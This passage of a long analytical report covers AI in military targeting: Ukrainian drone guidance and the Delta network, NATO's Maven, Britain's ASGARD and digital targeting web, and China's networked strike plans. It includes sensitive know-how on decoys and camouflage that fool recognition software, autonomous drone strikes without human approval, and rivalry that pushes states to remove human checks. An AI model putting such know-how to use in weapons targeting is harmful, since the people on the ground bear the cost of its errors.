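There is less agreement about decoys. In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence said that the AI in its mid-range attack drones can tell dummy Russian equipment from real equipment, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian decoys routinely fool Russian drone operators and artillery officers, and that machine vision is even easier to deceive. Both reports can be right, because a model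 that has seen many pictures of one inflatable tank can learn to recognise it as a fake, but the enemy then changes the design. Russian troops have also painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse the software, as a photograph in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) shows.

The Avengers team tests its models on a separate set of images that includes tanks under nets and in bushes. This is good practice because a model can do well on its training images by memorizing them. But the test can include only tricks that the team has already seen or thought of.

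The software's confidence rating is a poor guide to its accuracy here. Livingstone recounts that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force program was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. A good decoy looks like a real weapon, so a program that identifies targets by appearance may report the highest confidence when a decoy is most convincing.

A different kind of sensor gives a better check. An inflatable launcher may look real from above, but it has no warm engine and sends no radio signals. Skydio's newer drone can measure heat, and an electronic-warfare team may recognise a transmitter that a video analyst can't see. Delta can hold all of these observations on the same record, but it can also spread a mistake, since everyone in the area sees the first crew's label. Andreasen describes users choosing a label no more specific than the evidence allows,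 such as "car" or "unknown". Later crews then know that the object still has to be identified.

An enemy can also attack the network through its users. Russians who captured a phone could see Ukrainian positions or enter a false target. Ukraine uses strong login checks, limits what each person may see and can wipe a lost device remotely. In 2024 the remote-wiping software was still voluntary, although many soldiers used their own phones. Each record carries the reporter's name, so other users can ask about a suspicious entry, but this doesn't help if the person answering has stolen the reporter's account.

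### Hits in the last kilometre

Many Ukrainian developers have concentrated on the end of the flight, where drones are most likely to lose their link. The pilot selects a target on the screen and switches control to the drone, whose software tracks the target's image and steers towards it. CSIS, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

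If each drone succeeds with probability p, one hit takes 1/p drones on average:

- At 15%, 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 drones.
- At 75%, 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones.

The difference is even larger for a commander who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit, who needs 15 drones in the first case and two in the second. The saving in drones agrees with the success rates but isn't separate evidence for them, because needing eight or nine drones per hit is another way of describing a success rate of 11–13%.

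Several people from different units and companies confirmed the percentages, but nobody had the same crews fly both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. Some of those interviewed make the guidance modules. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from a brigade whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with a module costing about $70. That is encouraging, but it is only one brigade, and the article doesn't give the number of flights.

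The comparison also depends heavily on the pilot. CSIS puts the hit rate of highly skilled operators at 30–50% without AI guidance, and Kirichenko (2025) uses that range as the baseline for a rise to around 80%. For a pilot who hits 40% of the time, guidance that raises the rate to 75% cuts the average number of drones per hit from 2.5 to 1.3, a much smaller reduction than for a pilot who starts at eight or nine drones per hit.

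Some experienced pilots doubt that they gain even this much. The commander of the Typhoon drone unit, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, called his tests inconclusive because the target had to stand out from its background. He thinks a skilled pilot with good equipment can reach 80% by hand. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often fly the final attack themselves because they destroy more targets that way. They can aim at the weakest part of a tank and notice when the software has started tracking the wrong thing. CSIS counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, but such a strike may leave the tank repairable.

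The guidance is therefore most valuable to newer pilots and in places where jamming would defeat any pilot. Soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, which matters to an army short of people. It was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it had ordered. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the guidance covered only the last 100 to 1,000 metres of flight.

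None of these percentages measures whether the drone attacked the right target. A strike on a decoy, or on a civilian van mislabelled as military, may still count as a hit.

### When nobody can call the drone back

A drone that flies into a jammed area can crash, carry out the last order it received, or look for a target by itself. Most armies would rather not waste the drone, so jamming encourages them to put more of the software on board. At first, the software only has to finish an attack the pilot has started. If the pilot locks on to a tank from a kilometre away and the tank's jammer covers the last 300 metres, a drone flying at 100 km/h is out of contact for about 11 seconds. A person has approved the target, but nobody can supervise the end of the attack, whereas a Patriot crew can abort its missile in flight.

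The farther a drone is from its target when it loses its link, the longer it flies without contact. At 100 km/h, a drone that loses its link 20 km away flies alone for 12 minutes. That may be acceptable if the target is an oil refinery, which does not move. A truck will have moved, so a stored picture of where it stood is of little use. To attack it, the drone has to search the area, recognise a truck and classify it as the right one or close enough. The person who launched the drone has then chosen only an area and a type of target, and the software selects the specific truck.

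A central command can still manage much of this before launch by choosing the area, excluding towns, setting a time limit and deciding whether a drone that loses its target should dive into a field or look for another target. But a theatre-wide program can't correct a decision that a drone makes in radio silence, however good the program's information is.

Matviyuk says the operator always gives the final command to strike, to protect civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone company that Livingstone interviewed says the same. But Matviyuk wants more autonomy, and thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives where the targets are not camouflaged. According to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, developers had built each of the parts needed for drones that navigate, find, select and strike on their own, but had not yet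 combined them into a complete system. In August 2026 Andreasen described such systems as "uncommon".

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human approval. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially fields no such weapons. An attack without a link may leave no video or operator's log, so it would be hard to establish what the drones had attacked or whether anyone had surrendered. Diplomats have discussed such weapons for years without agreeing on binding rules.

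At short range, pilots can control drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the aircraft. Radio jamming can't affect this link, so the pilot keeps control until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers probably turned to fibre to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. Fibre-optic drones are much simpler than autonomous ones and preserve human control better.

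### Russia's network and the latest Ukrainian changes

Russia has come closer to the "reconnaissance-strike complex" that Soviet theorists imagined, largely by using cheap drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects* cites a Ukrainian soldier who said in summer 2025 that Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one supply road near Pokrovsk, so troops had to carry supplies on foot. Russia stepped up its attacks behind the front in January 2026, reaching targets up to 100–120 km from the front line, chiefly because its developers had begun fitting Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers, according to the institute's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. The satellite link lets a distant pilot keep watching and steering, but it also made Russian drones dependent on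 an American company. Russia has AI-guided drones too, though footage of its Lancet-3 showed hits on artillery and rocket launchers but no attacks on camouflaged targets. Much less is public about the software that passes targets between Russian units, so a fair comparison with Delta is impossible.

Ukraine is now adding AI to both its headquarters and its drones. In March 2026 the Ministry of Defence set up an AI centre called A1, whose projects range from faster analysis for commanders to steering drones in their final seconds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*. The drone guidance is most useful when the good connections that headquarters work depends on fail.

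In November Germany was preparing to become the first NATO country to use Delta. *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Germany will adapt the software for its own forces and help build new features, but will not have access to Ukraine's combat data. Germany will therefore need other evidence of how well the recognition models work, and other images if it wants to retrain them.

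## NATO and Britain: targeting with shared data

Ukraine's government can order all its forces to use one map, but NATO's 32 members own almost all the sensors and weapons the alliance would use in a war. Each government decides what intelligence to share with the others and which attacks its forces may join. A target report may therefore have to wait for a foreign government's permission even when every radio link works.

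### A British target for an allied weapon

In March 2026 British forces in Norway practised handing targets to allies. *UK's digital targeting web tested with UK Commando Force in Norway* (Rozouvan, 2026) relays the account of Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, one of the officers in charge. Royal Marines on the ground received data from British sources, passed the important parts to an allied F-35 and connected to a HIMARS rocket launcher. A damage assessment then went back to the marines and to headquarters in Britain.

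Strasdin said this took "milliseconds", which can only describe sending the messages. Light takes about 11 milliseconds to travel through 2,200 km of optical fibre, roughly the distance from London to northern Norway, but a person needs longer than that to study a picture of a wrecked launcher. Strasdin gave no figure for the whole strike.

Suppose a British drone spots a rocket launcher during a war and the nearest free weapon is American. Even if the two countries' systems are connected, Britain first has to release the information. The drone's video could reveal how much its camera can see, and an intercepted call could reveal which enemy radios Britain can listen to. The Americans may therefore get only a position, a time and the label "launcher".

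Allied systems that share target data have to interpret it the same way. Satellite navigation measures height from a mathematical model of the Earth, while most maps measure it from sea level, and in Norway the two differ by tens of metres. If the British system sends one kind of height and the American system reads it as the other, the weapon receives the wrong target height even though neither program has malfunctioned.

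Britain and the United States may also have different targeting rules. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill explain in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) that a British directive defines whom and what British forces may target and who may make which decisions. Other allies have their own rules, and in NATO operations a national representative can often play a "red card" to keep that country's forces out of a strike. If the launcher is parked beside a farmhouse, Britain might refuse an attack that the United States would approve, but it can't easily stop the Americans once they have the launcher's position.

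Tollast and colleagues warn that poorly connected allies could fire scarce missiles at the same target twice, or that one ally's system could present a site as a legitimate target when another ally has marked it as a risk to civilians. The second mistake resembles the failure at Minab, where an analyst's note never reached the target database. Between allies, secrecy rules could block such a note even if the databases had a working link.

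### Releasing intelligence in time

No official can review a request to share data about a rocket launcher that will leave in two minutes, so governments have to agree on the rule beforehand. For instance, they could agree that the position and type of any rocket launcher in a given area may go to five named allies, but not the image. Software can then apply the rule to each report.

In the American version of Maven, the language-model search of disclosure rules is part of a larger function called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. CSIS describes this function as a central portal that also processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partners' networks. It could save a lot of time, but CSIS gives no figures for time saved or mistaken releases. If software handled 10,000 reports a day and wrongly released one in 1,000, it would send ten reports a day to allies who should not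 see them, with no way to recall them.

The software also needs a label it can read showing how secret each item is. NATO's standards STANAG 4774 and 4778 set a common format for these labels and a way of attaching them to data, so that a gateway between two networks can read a label and pass or block the item. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that NATO's version of Maven complies with both. Compliance lets one country's computers read another's labels, but it doesn't stop over-cautious officials from classifying data too highly.

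Removing the source from a report creates a further problem, because the recipient can no longer tell whether two reports are independent. Suppose that staff think a building is equally likely to be a headquarters or not, and that a report about it is right 80% of the time. If a British and a French report independently call it a headquarters, the probability rises to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

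If both reports come from the same British intercept, the right figure is still 80%, but fusion software that receives only the two national reports will calculate 94%. Allies could avoid this by giving each original observation an anonymous number that stays attached to every report based on that observation. The recipient would recognise that the reports share a source without learning who was listening to whom.

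### Who answers for the strike

The state that fires the weapon is responsible for the attack, and its officers have to do everything feasible to verify the target. They can't meet that duty just by trusting an ally's label, although what is feasible depends partly on what the ally lets them see. The state that found the target may be responsible too. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if it had committed it itself.

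Automation makes the word "knows" harder to apply. When American troops passed "points of interest" to Ukraine, people on both sides handled each one. If a British network sends an ally 1,000 detections a day under a standing rule, there may be no British officer who knows what became of any of them. Britain would still know the general pattern, and would find it hard to plead ignorance if the ally had repeatedly used the feed to bomb civilians.

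The choice of weapon can also raise a legal problem, because Britain has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions and the United States has not. The treaty lets British forces fight alongside Americans but forbids them to expressly request cluster munitions when they alone control the choice of munition. If software pairs a target from British forces with an American cluster rocket, it is unclear whether anyone has made a request. Programmers can avoid the question by excluding that pairing, but they need to know about the treaty.

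Investigators would need a record of who found the target, what evidence the allies exchanged and who approved the attack. The allies would have to agree in advance to share that record. After Minab, US Central Command restricted access to interviews even among its own officers, so a foreign government would have little reason to expect to see such material.

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, finalised its purchase of a NATO version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Janes (2025) reports that the procurement took six months, one of the quickest in NATO's history, and that Maven was already active in nine member countries.

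Palantir's Maven AI appealed to NATO because it had joined separate databases inside the American military and might do the same for some or all of the alliance's members, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Janes (2026) reports that by March 2026 Maven was running at NATO's joint headquarters in Brunssum, the Netherlands, and that the joint headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start installing it that spring.

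The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It also received full security accreditation for NATO's classified network. According to Rozouvan, users built more than 50 applications on it during 2025.

These milestones show that headquarters can run the software and are allowed to put secrets on it, but not how much national intelligence the members contribute. The clearest public example of its use is the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where it automated the writing of scripted events and the responses of the opposing force. NATO's Allied Command Transformation describes it as a "day-to-day workbench" for the teams that build exercises. This use saves staff time, but it is quite different from targeting, and data about a scripted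 enemy don't need clearance from a disclosure office in Washington or Paris.

### ASGARD and the digital targeting web

Britain belongs to NATO's network and is building its own. The British Army's part of the British network is ASGARD, which combines sensors and decision software with artillery, long-range missiles, aircraft and single-use drones. UK Defence Journal's *British Army unveils lethal ASGARD targeting system* reports that the government announced it in October 2024, issued contracts in January 2025 and had a prototype in the field four months later. Soldiers tried it in Estonia during NATO's Exercise Hedgehog.

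That is very fast for a defence project. The claims about performance are less informative. UK Defence Journal quotes the claim "What took hours, now takes minutes", but doesn't give the steps covered or the number of trials. The British Army expects the system to make it ten times more lethal over ten years. Breaking Defense (2025) adds interim goals of doubling lethality by 2027 and tripling it by 2030. None of these accounts defines lethality. If it means targets destroyed, the number of missiles will matter as much as the software. An army that finds 300 targets a day instead of 30, but has only 20 missiles, can still hit at most 20 targets, although it may choose better ones.

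*ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, November 2026) reported that a ground robot had fed targets into ASGARD in Kenya. The robot's manufacturer says this made the process from sensing to striking ten times faster. Even if the true gain in speed was smaller, the trial is good evidence that ASGARD can accept another company's sensor.

ASGARD is supposed to feed a wider "digital targeting web" that connects the army, navy, air force and cyber forces. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes a hypothetical case in which a ship detects drones heading for an island base. The ship shoots down some and reports the rest to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and send a nearby jet.

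The promised delivery date has become harder to interpret. DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement body, wrote that the web would be "fully delivered by 2027". On 5 January 2026 the responsible minister, Pollard, promised the first elements that year but declined to give a date for full implementation (*Military Intelligence*, written answer). Sixteen days later Pollard said the ministry remained committed to delivering the web by 2027. Both answers can be true if 2027 brings a usable network that the ministry then keeps extending. But RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* had pointed out in 2025 that the initiative had no defined end state or overall measures. Without them, almost any extra integration could count as delivery.

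RUSI's judgement was more favourable by November 2026, when *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* found strong foundations and significant progress in the concept and the technical work. It still recommended giving the team in charge more authority over budgets, publishing a set of technical standards and testing at realistic scale.

The cost has grown well beyond the £1 billion announced in 2025. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reports these figures from the government's investment plan of 30 June:

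| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Additional money for the targeting web | £1.8 billion |
| Of the web's funding to 2029/30: shared digital infrastructure | £420 million |
| Of the web's funding to 2029/30: connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons | £740 million |
| Web and wider "digital backbone", 2030–35 | at least £17 billion |

The last row works out at about £3.4 billion a year over five years, but it includes networks and computing that the forces would need anyway. The ministry also has to protect the systems it connects. In December 2025 its head of digital strategy called the forces' data and network "exceptionally vulnerable", according to Rozouvan (2025), *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over ‘exceptionally vulnerable' networks*.

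Tollast and colleagues object to one of the web's official principles, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it", arguing that safeguards add steps and so take time. Their objection is slightly too strong, since an automatic search of a no-strike list can replace a slower manual one. But the principle gives staff no guidance for the case that matters most, when a proper check would take ten minutes and the target will leave in five.

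### Fighting without headquarters

*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025) calls for a complete redesign because a network built around a few headquarters gives an enemy only a few things to destroy. The article appeared in the journal of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany that works for NATO. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal and intelligence officer, argues that the alliance's methods date from wars in which it controlled the air, had free use of satellites and could send video to another continent for analysis. It could not rely on any of these against an equal opponent.

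The other argument for AI is capacity. In Libya in 2011, NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day against a fairly weak state. Hart expects a major war to require hundreds, and wants AI to raise capacity more than tenfold without more staff. Each target would then get less than a tenth of the human time it gets now.

Hart would equip ships, aircraft and ground units with computing power and copies of the data, and give their commanders authority in advance. In the article's Baltic example, a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish troops lose contact with headquarters. They share their sensor data, process it locally and keep attacking, then update the central system when the link returns. A "command rheostat" would tighten or loosen control depending on the type of target. Leaders would keep control of strikes that might provoke nuclear escalation, while software could engage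 enemy artillery, potentially without a person involved in the decision.

The argument for local data is strong, and Ukraine's experience under jamming supports it. Hart advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, so the recommendation to buy a lot of it deserves some caution. The case for removing people is weaker. Hart says artillery and missile systems need engagement faster than people can decide, but a rocket launcher that stays in place for two minutes leaves time for a person to look at a picture, if the software has saved time elsewhere.

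Tollast and colleagues found that British ministers and senior officers have grown used to close involvement in sensitive strikes, but delegation is harder to avoid when there are many strikes. With 300 strikes a day, a minister who spent five minutes on each would need 25 hours.

Cut-off units also lose the means of coordinating. If three allied units can each see the same two launchers and choose between them at random, all three will pick the same one a quarter of the time:

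2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

The other launcher then escapes. Commanders can prevent this by dividing the area beforehand, which requires no radio link. Secrecy is a harder problem to solve, because the Finnish troops can use Norwegian intelligence offline only if Norway has let them carry it on their computer, which the enemy may capture.

### One American supplier or many national systems

NATO bought Maven while relations between Europe and Washington were tense, and it still faces the question of what would happen if an American government or company withdrew support. The officer running the project, US Army Colonel Arnel David, answers that the system is "NATO sovereign-owned", with NATO's data on NATO's servers in its own data centres. This should prevent Palantir from switching off a remote service, but NATO would still need security fixes and engineers if the company stopped providing them.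 The 50 applications increase NATO's dependence because it might have to rebuild them on any replacement.

Language models should be easier to replace than the platform itself. NATO's version already supports models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. The Pentagon learned the value of having alternatives in 2026, when it quarrelled with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting other models to secret networks took a lot of work. If the American government found it hard to replace one component from an American company, NATO would probably find it much harder to replace the whole platform.

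Britain has spread its risk in ASGARD across many suppliers. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports four-year contracts with 26 companies, including Germany's Helsing, Britain's QinetiQ, and the American companies Anduril and Oracle. The ministry can replace one supplier without losing the whole system, but somebody has to make the companies' products work together.

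The same problem is much worse between states. If all 32 members built separate systems and wrote a translator for each pair, they would need

32 × 31 / 2 = 496 translators

and every software update could break some of them. With a common standard, each member needs only one connection to it. A single platform is one way to get a common standard, but members can also agree on data formats and leave each country to choose its software. UK Parliament (2026) records the government's assurance that it is developing the targeting web in line with NATO standards. That gives Britain a chance of working with NATO's Maven without depending on it entirely.

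A sensible test would be to disconnect NATO's Maven during an exercise and see whether two allies could pass a target through their national systems with its secrecy label, source number and no-strike warnings intact. RUSI expects Steadfast Defender, NATO's largest exercise, to be the main test of Britain's web in 2027. Even if the national systems passed, the alliance would rely on American satellites and intelligence for many of its targets, and replacing those would cost far more than replacing Palantir.

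## China's plans for networked precision strike

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), own most of the parts of a theatre-wide strike network, which they would use mainly to keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan. They can pass a target from their satellites to their missiles without a foreign government's permission. But the PLA has not fought a war since 1979, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* points out. Although its aims and purchases are well documented, there is very little evidence about how well the parts of the network work together.

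### War between systems

PLA theorists see modern war as a contest between two systems, each made up of sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons. The aim is to paralyse the enemy's system by striking the parts the rest depends on. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, call this "system destruction warfare". For example, if 40 American fighters could reach Taiwan only by refuelling from eight tankers, destroying the tankers would keep all 40 out of the battle.

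In 2021 PLA writers began to discuss a new "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), explains that networked sensors and command posts would let a central command combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace against weak points in the American system. AI would process the data fast enough for commanders to act.

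Finding a weak point is harder for software than recognising a tank. A satellite image can show eight tanker aircraft at a base, but not the twelve others that could fly in from elsewhere. The software would have to infer from incomplete evidence which units depend on which, and the enemy has good reason to hide its spares.

In November 2020 the PLA issued a trial version of its joint doctrine that set out for the first time how its theatre commands should organise joint operations. The previous generation of doctrine dated from 1999. According to the Pentagon, PLA leaders complain that they can't update doctrine continually as they learn from other wars.

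### Following a ship at 30 knots

The Pentagon estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, or about 2,800–3,700 km. Planners can record the position of an airfield on Guam years in advance, but an aircraft carrier keeps moving. If nobody knows its course, it could be anywhere in a circle that grows with the time since a sensor last saw it:

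area = π × (speed × time)²

At 30 knots, or about 56 km/h, the circle grows quickly:

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest the ship can have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 16 km | 780 km² |
| 35 minutes | 32 km | 3,300 km² |
| 1 hour | 56 km | 9,700 km² |
| 6 hours | 333 km | 350,000 km² |

The PLA needs some sensors that cover huge areas in low detail and others that look closely at whatever those find, because no single kind of sensor can search the whole ocean in detail. A semicircle with a radius of 2,000 nautical miles covers about 21.5 million km². Photographing it would take about 54,000 detailed satellite images if each covered 20 km by 20 km. But if a radar had detected a ship an hour earlier, about 24 images would cover everywhere the ship could be.

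China's over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere, provide rough surveillance. The Pentagon thinks they can probably detect ships and aircraft between the first island chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, and the second, which includes Guam. Radar aircraft, drones and navy ships add radar tracks and intercepted signals.

By the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites capable of reconnaissance, 67 of them launched that year, according to the Pentagon report. The same report also gives a total of more than 359 for January 2024. The two totals probably count different kinds of satellite, since 67 launches would raise 359 only to 426. The fleet is much larger than it was in 2018. It includes a satellite in geostationary orbit that can watch the same region continuously, and others in low orbit that detect and track objects automatically.

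The next problem is the delay between seeing the ship and hitting it. Suppose that analysts and headquarters take 20 minutes to turn an image into a launch order and the missile flies for 15 minutes. The ship then has 35 minutes to move. Software that cut the 20 minutes to two would leave the ship 17 minutes to move and reduce the area it could be in to less than a quarter.

Even 780 km² may be too large an area for a missile's own seeker to search. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, argues that some strikes at very long range would be difficult or impossible unless the missile received new target positions in flight. An update three minutes before impact would shrink the search area to about 24 km², but it requires a sensor that is watching the ship at that moment and a link to the missile that survives jamming.

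China is building new communications satellites partly to support networked precision strike. It launched the first batches of two large constellations, Qianfan and Xingwang, in 2024. A dedicated fibre-optic network also connects PLA sites and extends to China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. The fibre is hard to jam, but the islands are vulnerable to attack because their locations are fixed.

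These sensors and weapons belong to different services, and the joint theatre commands are supposed to bring them together, each in its own region. In 2024 the Eastern Theatre Command's joint operations centre ran two large exercises around Taiwan, Joint Sword-2024A and B. The second was partly a test of joint command, and the PLA also emphasised coordination between theatres.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

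The best public evidence about the software comes from procurement notices. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, used a language model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves. Most of the targeting notices concerned finding, fixing and tracking, and a few concerned battle damage assessment.

Many of the requests were relevant to targeting a moving carrier. The PLA wanted software to combine reports from several kinds of sensor into one track of a ship, remove background clutter from sensor data, and help missiles distinguish targets from their surroundings. It also wanted models of normal shipping, built from the signals that merchant vessels broadcast, which would make unusual ships easier to detect. In other notices, it asked for better ways to hear American submarines. In one, it asked for a system to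 control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

A notice proves that somebody in the PLA wanted a product, not that a company delivered it or that it worked. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The collection contains no classified notices and no requests for major weapons systems. Probasco and colleagues also chose not to count the notices by task, so the study doesn't measure how much of the PLA's effort goes into targeting. Their reading of the notices is hard to check because the notices are no longer online and the study doesn't cite individual documents.

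Chinese research is consistent with these plans. Defense One (2025) describes Aiwu LLM+, a system from a police engineering university that uses language models to help plan tasks inside command software. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, reports on a software agent that chooses its own tools to analyse satellite data. Its developers say it overcomes obstacles without human help. Both descriptions rest on the researchers' accounts of their own work, and neither system is known to be in use at a theatre command.

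### How mature is the network?

The nearest thing to a public demonstration is China's full-size model of an American carrier on a desert range, which Trevithick shows in a satellite photograph. Missile crews can use the model to test whether a seeker recognises a carrier's shape, but not whether the network can find a carrier in the Pacific and track it while its escorts jam radars and release decoys.

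Mike Rounds, a US senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, said in December 2026 that China had built its own version of the American Joint Fires Network. Trevithick quotes him as saying that AI was entering the Chinese network "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Rounds probably knows things that the public doesn't, but he gave no figures or examples.

For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed sailors, aircrew and soldiers from six countries or territories who had dealt directly with the PLA. They conclude that the PLA could have serious trouble with targets it had not planned for in advance, including most ships at sea. They also expect problems with joint operations and with a command structure in which a political commissar shares authority with the military commander. They deliberately looked for weaknesses because they think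 most studies of the PLA concentrate on its strengths.

These judgements are compatible, because a country can add satellites and software quickly while its staffs still lack practice in using them together. War on the Rocks notes that many of the Pentagon's figures stop in late 2024 or early 2025, so they can't show how much has changed in the past year. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) puts China behind the United States overall, but cites a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may lead in AI for drone swarms.

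China very probably has the sensors and missiles to threaten large ships far from its coast. It has not proven that it can do so repeatedly after both sides have begun attacking each other's satellites and headquarters.

### Doubts in Chinese military writing

Chinese specialists have raised many of these problems themselves. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* reported that they worried about how the PLA collects and manages data, the quality of its sensors, its weak testing standards and whether its communications would survive an intense war. They also doubted that the PLA could develop AI that its users could trust.

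The *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, often discusses who should make decisions when AI is used. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched its articles from 2018 to mid-2026 for particular phrases. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the increase came from growing coverage of AI, which rose from 967 articles to 2,513, but the share of that coverage supporting human authority also rose, from about 4.7% to 6.1%.

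A newspaper controlled by the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, is evidence of what the PLA is willing to state officially, but not of what officers believe or what their software does. Other military writers go further, including Major General Zhu, who heads a PLA engineering university. He wrote that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report.

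The *PLA Daily* has also warned that a model trained on skewed data could direct fire at secondary targets. Lim counted 77 articles on AI and data quality in 2025, up from nine in 2018. The term for fabricated data appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

Yet Lim found no article connecting fabricated military reports to the purges of senior officers, which have left the seven-seat CMC with two members, one of them China's leader, Xi Jinping. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that everything is fine. If units report that 90 of 100 missile launchers are ready when only 70 are, planning software will accept a plan that needs 80, and the plan will fail however good the algorithm is. The CMC evidently knows about such reporting, because it warns against "fabricated training results" in its new disciplinary rules.

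Lim argues that the damage falls mainly on software that uses reports written by people. A program that looks for ships in radar images would suffer much less. False reports would therefore harm campaign planning more than carrier recognition.

Analysts disagree about what the Chinese leadership wants from AI. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weak officers. FPRI (2025) likewise describes AI war games as a substitute for combat experience. Lim finds almost no support in the *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders' judgement, though the PLA could still buy software for a purpose its newspaper does not endorse. A war game can give staff officers useful practice, but if its designers are wrong about how the Americans would fight, the officers will learn the same mistake.

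### What the military press draws from Maven

In October 2026 the *PLA Daily* reviewed the American Maven platform in *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), published on China Military Online. Its writers, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, admire how Maven joins the services' data and shortens the path to a strike. They describe its wartime use, including in Iran, but don't mention the Minab school. They credit foreign media for these accounts, so the article adds no independent evidence of Maven's performance.

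Zhang and Li also list weaknesses. Recognition gets worse under jamming, in cities and against camouflage. Storing secret data in one place makes it an attractive target. The volume of output can overwhelm a commander, and allies' laws restrict data sharing.

A military that aims to destroy an enemy's systems could also use this list to choose targets. China's own network would share most of these weaknesses. It would avoid the problem of allies' laws, because China relies much less on allies, but a centralised command has at least as much to lose from an attack on its data and headquarters.

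### Fear of being slower

China and the United States each worry that the other will find and strike targets first. If missiles can destroy satellite ground stations, airfields and headquarters in the first hour, waiting becomes dangerous. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) argues that American military AI encourages pre-emptive strikes and an arms race. It recommends that China strengthen its own AI forces while promoting international rules. American analysts could cite the call for stronger Chinese AI forces as a reason to speed up American military AI development.

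A simple game shows how rivalry could push both sides to remove human checks. Each side ranks automating alone as the best outcome (4), followed by both keeping their checks (3), both automating (2), and being the only one to keep checks (1). Each side does better by automating whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its checks and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Both therefore automate and get 2, although they could have had 3 if both had kept their checks.

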